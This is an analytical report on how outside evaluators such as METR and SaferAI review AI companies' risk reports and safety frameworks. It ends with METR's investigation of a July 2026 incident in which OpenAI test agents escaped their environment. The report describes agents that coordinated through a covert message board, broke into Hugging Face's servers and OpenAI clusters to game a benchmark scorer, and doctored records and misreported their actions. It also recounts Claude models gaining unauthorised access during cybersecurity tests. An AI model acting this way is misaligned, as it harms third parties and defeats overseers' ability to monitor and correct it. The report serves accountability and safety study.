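Before its first company-wide report, Anthropic published one more report on a single model, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to show that its models were below the threshold for automating AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

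According to METR (2026), this report names the factors that reduce the risk on each pathway and estimates how strong each factor is, so readers can dispute the assessment of one pathway without rejecting the whole report. Five passages were missing from the public text, but METR was able to read all of them.

METR reviewed the 11 February version of the report, then a revised version it received on 3 March. It published both reviews on 12 March, with an appendix on how they differed (METR, 2026). The public version was still the old one at that point. METR expected Anthropic to update it to match the revision's content, and promised to publish another review if the final text changed METR's opinions. Readers can compare the two reviews to see roughly what changed after outside comment.

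METR had a more serious complaint about Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first to cover the whole company. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. On 8 May METR (2026) replied that the section did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because Anthropic had missed a scenario in which AI greatly speeds up research before it can do all of it.

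Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI takes over 70 days' worth of the work and does it ten times as fast, in 7 days. People still need 30 days for the rest, so the project now takes 37 days, which is 2.7 times as fast. The real gain would probably be smaller, because progress also depends on computing power. Evidence that AI cannot do the remaining 30 days of work would show that full automation is a long way off, but it would not rule out a large acceleration. Anthropic's threshold at the time concerned a doubling of the rate of AI progress, not the replacement of every researcher.

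METR had access to unpublished material for this review but probably didn't need it to notice the gap. Someone who knew the subject could have found the gap by comparing the published argument with the ways research might speed up.

Anthropic then proposed changes to the section, and METR updated its review to take them into account. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR could not compel Anthropic to do more. The review also came late, because by May Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the argument METR was criticising did not cover.

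### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August appeared on the 14th and covers the company's models as of 15 July. It groups scenarios under three "threat models": misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Criminals using a model to attack an electricity company, as in the invented blackout, do not seem to fit any of them. Anthropic's framework for California does cover cyber offence, so a reader can find this gap by comparing the two documents. The policy says that it is not designed to be comprehensive and concentrates on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most.

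The report also covers Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. This goes well beyond what the state laws require.

The section on misalignment makes eight claims. Several are about how likely a model is to be misaligned. They distinguish known misalignment from misalignment that staff might have missed, and behaviour that appears in all contexts from behaviour that appears only in some. Others are about whether the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient".

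The rest of the argument depends on that claim. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance that a model has a serious hidden misalignment, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail to prevent a catastrophe. The risk is 0.8%. Staff can arrive at the 40% only by testing the safeguards against the pathways on their list. If they missed an important pathway and the true figure is 70%, the risk is 1.4%, and the tests would not reveal the mistake. So Anthropic is right to claim explicitly that its scenarios are sufficient, because critics can then challenge the claim. Anthropic discusses it in about two pages.

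The same part of the report also sets out individual pathways, matters outside its scope, and limitations. One limitation is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger. The report is structured much like a safety case, although Anthropic calls it a risk report, and some people now defend that choice of form.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. The Next Web reports that Anthropic attributed the increase to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. But Anthropic also said that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and that it had raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty. The new rating was therefore based partly on something other than the eight claims, and a reader who accepted all eight might still have arrived at "very low".

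The report includes a review of this section by an instance of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. It opened with the obvious conflict of interest and found the section largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

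- One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, although it could have published an abstract version.

The review also disclosed that senior people had argued on both sides of the decision to raise the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that the first two deserved more detail, which it would have added given more time. It published the report with the incident still redacted. The reviewer was an AI model made by Anthropic, so it was not independent, and its 24-minute search was short for a large company's records. Still, without the review the public would not have known about the disagreement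 over the rating or how informative the redacted incident was.

### What the February report left out

The August report also corrected the February one. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Between May 2025 and April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Many of the firms that hired them did not screen them adequately.

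When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used a model to search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests. They found a handful of conversations with a possible dual use but no clearly concerning misuse, and the company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

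Anthropic now wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and concluded that other, similar problems it did not know about were now more likely. A company that finds one scenario missing from its list has good reason to increase its estimate for the ones it has yet to find. Estimating the risk in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category requires evidence of this kind.

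METR's published reviews from that spring dealt with sabotage and automated research, so they did not check the biological scenarios. Even a review that covered those scenarios might have missed the gap in the filters' coverage. The February report assumed that the filters covered the traffic that mattered, and a reviewer who read only that report would have had little reason to doubt it. To find the gap, someone had to ask which parts of the company used the models without filters and verify the answer.

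Another discovery suggests that outside review can help even before the reviewer reads anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that a partner had mistakenly connected to the open internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

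The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's sabotage report on that model and both of METR's reviews of it came out in February and March, before anyone at Anthropic had identified the incident. METR therefore could not learn about it, even though it could read all five redacted passages. Outside reviewers with full access to what a company has written can still miss incidents if the company hasn't searched its own records.

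### What METR could read and what it could print

METR's access has varied a great deal from one review to the next.

| Anthropic's document | METR's review | What METR could read | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on sabotage, October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions, and other unpublished material | Agreed on the level of risk, with doubts about some arguments |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | The redacted passages and a revised version | Anthropic revised the text and METR reviewed both versions |
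| Section on automated research, February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | Additional unpublished material | METR found the conclusion inadequately supported and a scenario missing |
| Section on misalignment, August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | The internal report only | Minor changes to the review after Anthropic's comments |
| Section on automated research, August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | METR agreed that risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold |

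The review of the August misalignment section took place under the most restrictive terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and base it only on the internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication. It did neither, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. But because Anthropic had this power, readers cannot know whether it would have allowed a harsher review to be published.

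Anthropic had already announced better terms on 15 October, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions under the new terms, but it can still require some redactions.

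The first results came three weeks later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagrees with Anthropic on a narrower point, finding it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An early warning is less useful the later it comes, and METR gave its opinion 113 days after 15 July.

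METR also published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Withholding it may also protect Anthropic's profits, but there is a safety argument for doing so. If the danger is that AI research accelerates out of control, a public account of how one company accelerated it could make the danger worse.

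Because of the redactions, readers of METR's assessment mostly have to trust METR. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. A second outside expert would be especially valuable in that situation, but they cannot reinterpret evidence that the company has removed. By contrast, critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* had its figures, so in 1978 they could show that it had miscalculated the strontium in a river.

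METR's terms at least allow it to tell readers whether Anthropic removed anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on what was removed. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, though some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. The same kind of disclosure would also suit a risk scenario that had been dropped.

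METR's employee-like access also puts it in a much better position to look for such a scenario. A reviewer with only the finished report must think of the missing pathogen independently, while one who can read internal messages and talk to staff might learn about the meeting where they dropped it. Nothing in the November findings shows that METR has searched for rejected scenarios.

### Why both sides accept this arrangement

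Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give evaluators the information and let them publish reasoned conclusions. It wants the evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and says they need expertise and independence, including owning no shares in the company.

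METR gets access that no law would give it. It could have refused to work under a veto, but then the public would have had no outside review of the August misalignment section. It accepted poor terms and described them at the top of the review, so readers could discount the result accordingly. METR has also tried other arrangements, including an investigation inside OpenAI after an incident there.

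The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that all this amounts to very little, because METR is not independent, has too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

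METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than most auditors. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies do provide access and free use of their models. Still, METR cannot do this kind of review without access, so it has something to lose by offending a company. Its record is somewhat reassuring, since it rejected the argument of one section in May and disputed a threshold in November. However, both criticisms concerned how well Anthropic had supported its case. METR has not yet had to tell the company that a model is too dangerous to use, so nobody knows how the arrangement would work in that situation.

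Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank cannot remove its supervisor, and the regulator can give the bank orders, whereas METR's team is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. In Bovens's terms, METR can ask questions and pass judgement, but the only consequence it can impose is bad publicity, and Anthropic controls some of what METR may make public.

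Publicity has had some effect. Anthropic revised two documents while METR was reviewing them, and it found an incident it had missed while preparing material for METR. But the company decided on its own to re-rate the February risk and raise the rating for misalignment, which were the corrections with the largest consequences.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. More reviewers would bring expertise that METR lacks, perhaps including that of the virologist in the earlier example.

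## Rating published safety frameworks from outside

METR could read Anthropic's drafts because Anthropic gave it access. Most outsiders have only what companies publish, and the French non-profit SaferAI grades companies on that material. Its first ratings, in October 2024, drew on any public information and scored companies out of five. Chow (2024) reported in TIME that xAI came last. According to SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, every company was still far from the score above four that would indicate strong risk management.

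SaferAI then narrowed the evidence it used. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded only the frameworks, not research papers or reports on particular models. They argued that a framework commits a company to future conduct, whereas a model report may describe something the company did only once. The change also stopped big companies from scoring well simply because they publish more.

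The study covers Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve had promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, made the same promise but had not published one, so they have no score. Of the twelve, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

### Where the 65 criteria come from

The graders scored companies against the risk management scheme in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). This is also a SaferAI paper, and three of its authors worked on the rating. The scheme draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It has four parts, each worth a quarter of a company's score: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reducing the risk, and governing the whole process.

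To identify risks, developers should cover those already known from the literature (40% of the marks for this part) and model, step by step, how each risk could lead to harm (40%). They should also search for unknown risks through open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe a model without a fixed list of things to look for (20%).

Stelling and colleagues divided the four parts into 65 criteria and scored each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the parts and another did it for governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency. The published appendix explains all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks and suggestions for improvement, so a reader who disputes a score can find the passage it depends on.

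Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. The standard is deliberately aspirational, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They offer a fairer comparison with a composite framework that takes the best-scoring text on each criterion from any company. This composite would score 54%.

Nine companies scored zero on the search for unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. In an early version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set up a workstream to find new categories of risk and called its existing ones "almost certainly not exhaustive", but the version that SaferAI graded had dropped this.

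### Justifying what a framework leaves out

One criterion asks whether "exclusions are clearly justified and documented". Campos and colleagues had set a demanding rule: a developer should leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The rating relaxes this and accepts any one of three kinds of justification:

- academic literature or scientific consensus
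- the company's own threat modelling, if it discloses it
- validation by outside experts, if it names them and gives their reasons.

A company earns extra credit if it says what would bring an excluded risk back into scope. It can also meet the criterion by excluding no risks, provided it covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control, and breaks loss of control down into parts such as deception and self-replication.

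This criterion makes up 5% of the total score (half of 40% of a quarter). Only one other criterion, how well a framework covers the known risks, has as much weight.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Justifying exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 10% |
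| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% |

NVIDIA's framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. It leaves out loss of control and automated AI research without giving a reason, even though NVIDIA drew on several databases of AI incidents and says it checked its list against academic research, where both risks appear often. The graders gave the framework 10%, apparently because it acknowledges that frontier models may carry "speculative risks" beyond a well-defined set.

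METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks specific to particular uses instead of focusing only on catastrophes. Perhaps NVIDIA, which mainly sells chips, thinks its own models are too weak to escape anyone's control. An outsider could test that claim against the models, but NVIDIA doesn't make it in its framework.

NVIDIA's risk scoring has a similar problem. It multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a score from 1 to 64. In its worked example, disinformation scores 49, and 5 once a filter blocks toxic prompts. Stelling and colleagues could not tell how NVIDIA reached either score or why 5 was acceptable.

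Cohere also scored 10%, although it explained that it rejected nuclear, radiological and self-replication risks because studies of their likelihood were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". The graders complained that Cohere did not say how it had reached this decision or what would change it. That criticism is fair, but the score seems harsh because critics can respond to Cohere's reason with a better study, while NVIDIA gave no reasoning for them to respond to.

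OpenAI got the highest score, 50%. It tracks a capability most closely if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. It left nuclear weapons off its main list because, it explained, building one also takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment. The graders liked this explanation because it connects the exclusion to the steps an attacker would have to complete. They were less happy with how OpenAI explained dropping persuasion, which it said did not fit the definition of severe harm, without identifying which test it failed. They also thought that requiring a risk to be measurable might be too strict. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of the reactor study because it was similarly hard to measure, but a harm that nobody can measure yet may still be likely.

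Google DeepMind's score of 10% is puzzling, because Stelling and colleagues call it the only company to cover all four of the areas they suggest and praise it for breaking down loss of control. That looks like enough for a high score under the criterion's wording, since little remains to justify. They may have had a good reason for the low score, but they don't give it in their discussion of the results. Full marks would add 4.5 points to Google DeepMind's total and lift it from fifth place to roughly level with G42 in third.

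The criterion also covers only whole categories of risk. The invented company that dropped its pathogen scenario would lose no points, because its framework still covers biological weapons. Another criterion, worth 4% of the total, comes closer to covering such omissions. Companies score on it by publishing their risk models with the dangerous details removed, including the models they decided not to prioritise, and by listing the scenarios they identified and the experts involved.

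No company scored above 50% on that. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or pathways to harm. In one of Meta's scenarios, a model carries out every step of a break-in at a well-defended company, from entering the network to stealing secrets, for much less than criminals would charge. An outsider can challenge this scenario, for example by asking why the model has to do every step itself when criminals could do the hardest one. xAI described the steps by which a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Neither company attached a probability to any scenario.

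### After the ratings closed

Both leading companies have since changed their documents. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that SaferAI had graded. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers harmful manipulation, so part of the graders' complaint about persuasion is out of date.

Anthropic said the new version of its policy would make its decisions more transparent and accountable, but it might well score lower on SaferAI's criteria. The new version dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic had earned half marks on the pause criterion, which carries 3.25% of the total, so losing them would lower its score by about 1.6 points and probably put it behind OpenAI. SaferAI would count any promise in the policy to publish risk reports, but not the August 2026 Risk Report itself.

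Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise them. Stelling and colleagues cite him for the argument that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of its own risks. If staff know that finding a risk will trigger an expensive pause, they have a reason not to find it. A rating that rewards firm promises can't detect this effect, though a promise with "may" in it does give outsiders less to check.

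In July 2026, different graders reached a broadly similar verdict. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The longer version, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, says that the five leading American developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides. The index grades only nine companies, not including NVIDIA.

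### Grading documents

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they grade companies' written policies rather than their conduct. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card in July 2025, despite having committed to share evaluation results. The grades can also understate what a company has done. Anthropic lost marks because the policy they graded gave no reason for leaving out loss of control, but Anthropic's separate framework for California, published in December 2025, covers that risk. The researchers kept using the older policy because they considered it more comprehensive.

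These ratings also measure whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company can score well by promising outside audits, even if it then hires an incompetent auditor.

The weights are also a matter of judgement. If only risk identification counted, OpenAI would come first instead of Anthropic, G42 would fall from third to sixth, and xAI would rise from joint eighth to joint fourth. The risk identification column of the table is probably more useful than the overall ranking to someone who mainly wants to know whether a company has overlooked a risk. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, but such a connection would disqualify most auditors.

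A company can raise its score by adding text to its framework, without analysing any risk scenarios. Suppose NVIDIA added a paragraph explaining, with references, why it leaves out loss of control and automated research, and the graders raised its mark on exclusions from 10% to 50%. Its total would rise by two points to 18%, level with Amazon and Microsoft. Outsiders could then dispute NVIDIA's reasons, so this is one of the less harmful ways to chase a score.

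More ambitious promises are harder to trust. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that companies with weaker models find it easy to make promises they are under little pressure to keep. Ratings reward precision, which may offset some of the pressure that US state laws put on the leaders to keep their promises vague. But a few more percentage points in a non-profit's rating would probably not outweigh the advice of a company's lawyers.

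Public documents are most useful for comparing versions. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal bodies involved in safety decisions, and the third replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework. Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores, but acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the companies' internal practices had changed. Outsiders can't compare versions of risk scenarios in the same way until companies publish them.

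### Estimating how many scenarios are missing

With full scenario lists, outsiders could also estimate how many scenarios everyone had missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish.

Suppose two teams work independently on the ways a model could contribute to mass deaths. One lists 20 scenarios and the other 15, and 10 appear on both lists, so together they have found 25. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it was equally good at finding scenarios in general, its 20 are two-thirds of the total:

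N = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

About five scenarios are therefore on neither list. The Chapman estimate, a common refinement, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end: 21 × 16 / 11 − 1 ≈ 29.5. The refinement makes little difference here, but it still gives an answer when the lists have no scenarios in common.

Software engineers use this method, called capture-recapture, to decide when to stop inspecting a document for defects. Several inspectors read the document separately, and each one's list of defects counts as a catch. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that if many defects appear on only one inspector's list, many more probably remain. It also warns that useful estimates require at least four inspectors, so two teams are too few for much confidence. In the example, an overlap of 8 instead of 10 would raise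 the estimate from 30 to 37.5.

The method is hard to test because doing so requires knowing the right answer. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, reviews two attempts in software. Eick and colleagues applied the method to 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues put between 15 and 29 known defects back into each of four documents before professionals inspected them, so they could compare the estimates with the true counts. That test can't be run on AI catastrophes because nobody has a complete list of them.

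The estimate assumes that one team's finding a scenario doesn't make the other team more likely to find it. Two teams of AI risk specialists will probably violate this assumption, because they have similar training and have read the same papers. The estimate of 30 could therefore be wrong even if the counts are still 20, 15 and 10.

In the first case, both teams consist of computer security experts. There are 40 scenarios, but 10 involve biology and neither team would think of them. The teams do as well as before on the other 30. The formula still gives a total of 30, so the estimated number of missing scenarios is 5 when it is really 15.

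In the second case, 8 famous scenarios appear in every published taxonomy, and both teams copy them. Of the other 42, which are obscure, the first team finds 12 and the second finds 7, with 2 in common, the number expected by chance (12 × 7 / 42). The lists again have 20 and 15 entries with 10 in common, but 50 scenarios exist and 25 are on neither list. The famous scenarios inflate the overlap and make both teams look more thorough than they are.

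An analyst who suspected the second problem could set the famous scenarios aside and estimate the rest separately. More elaborate models also exist. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses them to predict how many bugs paid volunteers have yet to find. It sorts the models into four types by whether all bugs are equally easy to detect and whether all testers are equally skilled. Models that allow for hard-to-find bugs need more than two lists. None of these models can count scenarios that no team is capable of imagining, so adding a virologist would help more than improving the statistics.

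Other errors push the estimate up. If one team studies only biology and the other only cyberattacks, their lists will share almost no scenarios, and the formula will give a total that is far too high. Scenarios are also harder to match than fish. One team might write "blackout" where the other lists a direct attack on an electricity company and an attack through its supplier, and somebody has to decide whether that is one scenario or two. If the lists have the same scope and are carefully matched, a small overlap is decent evidence that both are incomplete, but a large overlap is much weaker evidence that they are complete.

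The number also doesn't measure severity. Five missing scenarios might all be minor variations on the hospital attack, or they might include the pathogen scenario.

Even so, the method suits this subject, because companies have good reasons to keep details secret. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that it needs only three counts: what the first inspector alone found, what the second alone found, and what both found. An auditor could match a developer's confidential list against an outside team's and publish three numbers, such as 10, 5 and 10, without describing any attacks. The developer would have to hand over its list as it stood before staff dropped any scenarios. Otherwise, the auditor would count the dropped ones as missed.

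## An investigation inside OpenAI after an incident

After an incident, outsiders can also test whether a company's list of risk scenarios is complete by checking whether the incident is on it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then let outside researchers into its offices to study how the models had behaved. The researchers learned far more than anyone could have from published documents, but OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could cover.

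### What happened in July

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack to decide what safeguards they need. In early July it started tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent must exploit a particular software flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant the agents to work separately and without open internet access. Most of the agents that caused the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

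Some agents got stuck on impossible tasks. They figured out how to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and then how to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining credentials and some private data. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that these actions were outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

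The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark. Most already had the string of characters that counts as a correct answer, but some had read a paper about ExploitGym online and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, but the leaders who handled the response did not know about the board. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The company acknowledged its models' role two days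 later.

Holz wrote in *Who checks what AI can do?* that people outside the labs had no way to discover, reproduce or verify incidents like this one. This slightly overstates the case, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. But only OpenAI had the records that could explain why the agents broke in.

### OpenAI's published scenarios

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, a day after the agents set up their second message board and two days before agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The strongest model it covers, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI rated Sol's hacking ability "High" but not "Critical", the top level, and reported that in tests Sol could not carry out "autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

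The rating may still have been right for Sol, because nearly all the other agents ran on the internal model, which the card does not cover. The agents also pooled their discoveries, and METR thinks the group reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability could not have reached alone, even over a long run. Testing one agent at a time would not show that. OpenAI had acknowledged when it previewed Sol that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used". The incident did not change the rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says the version of Sol released that month was still rated High and had the same safeguards.

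OpenAI's documents did cover parts of the scenario. The company disclosed in the system card that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. The card also has a section on models that undermine safeguards, but OpenAI treats this as a "research category", separate from the three areas in which it assesses models against its risk levels. The governance framework it published in May covers this kind of event under loss of control, but the reports on GPT-5.6 assign no tier for that risk, as the Midas Project complained.

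In the introduction to the card, OpenAI describes an attacker who has to complete a chain of steps to cause severe harm, with safeguards as barriers along the chain. In July, the danger came from OpenAI's own test. No human was directing the attack, and OpenAI had switched off many of those safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic had made a similar mistake when it overlooked the platforms on which its contractors used models without biological filters. Both companies had described their safeguards without accounting for a place where they did not run.

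Conventional outside testing would probably not have revealed the problem, because someone who tests one model through an outside connection can't see what another model is doing on the company's network. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Sol, done in partnership with OpenAI and dated 26 June. OpenAI says agents first gained administrator rights over the shared internal service that same day.

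### Six days on the premises

On 28 July METR proposed that companies keep a log of incidents in which AI agents misbehave and let someone investigate the worst ones in depth, an idea covered in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, because they noted gaps in the data in their drafts and OpenAI invited them back to fill those gaps.

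The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. METR had also proposed asking whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour, but the agreement left these questions out. It also excluded the safeguards, the extent of the breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

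OpenAI limited the outside investigation of its models' conduct to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It chose the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place that day, and METR's evidence supports this. But the dates exclude May, when staff missed the first warning, and the six days in which agents went on to take over part of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI investigated its own conduct and describes both events in its account. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. METR did not see the report before publication and was not asked to check it.

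Within those limits, METR had extensive access. It received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and it spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could ask for more data but could not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems. It also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from accessing too.

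METR checked whether the transcripts were complete. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200, including some from the earlier set. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts preserved a bit over 90% of that activity.

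This check resembles capture-recapture and has the same weakness, because OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching for traces of the board. An agent that communicated only in some other way would be missing from both records. METR found signs of other channels but thinks they carried little communication.

The agents had doctored some of the company's records because they were looking for ways to fool the scorer. Auditors usually worry that the company itself might do this. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, misreport something an agent did. METR found only small trials that were easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

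METR also had too much material to read, so it had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check in the time available. One agent described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. METR says it might not have noticed if the agents had lied.

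OpenAI also controlled how fast METR could work. Transcripts were often many millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). If the average was 5 million, reading all 1,300 transcripts once would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at the speed OpenAI first allowed, but 16 minutes at the speed it allowed on the third visit. The slower speed would seriously constrain an investigator who needs to go through the material dozens of times, with a different question each time.

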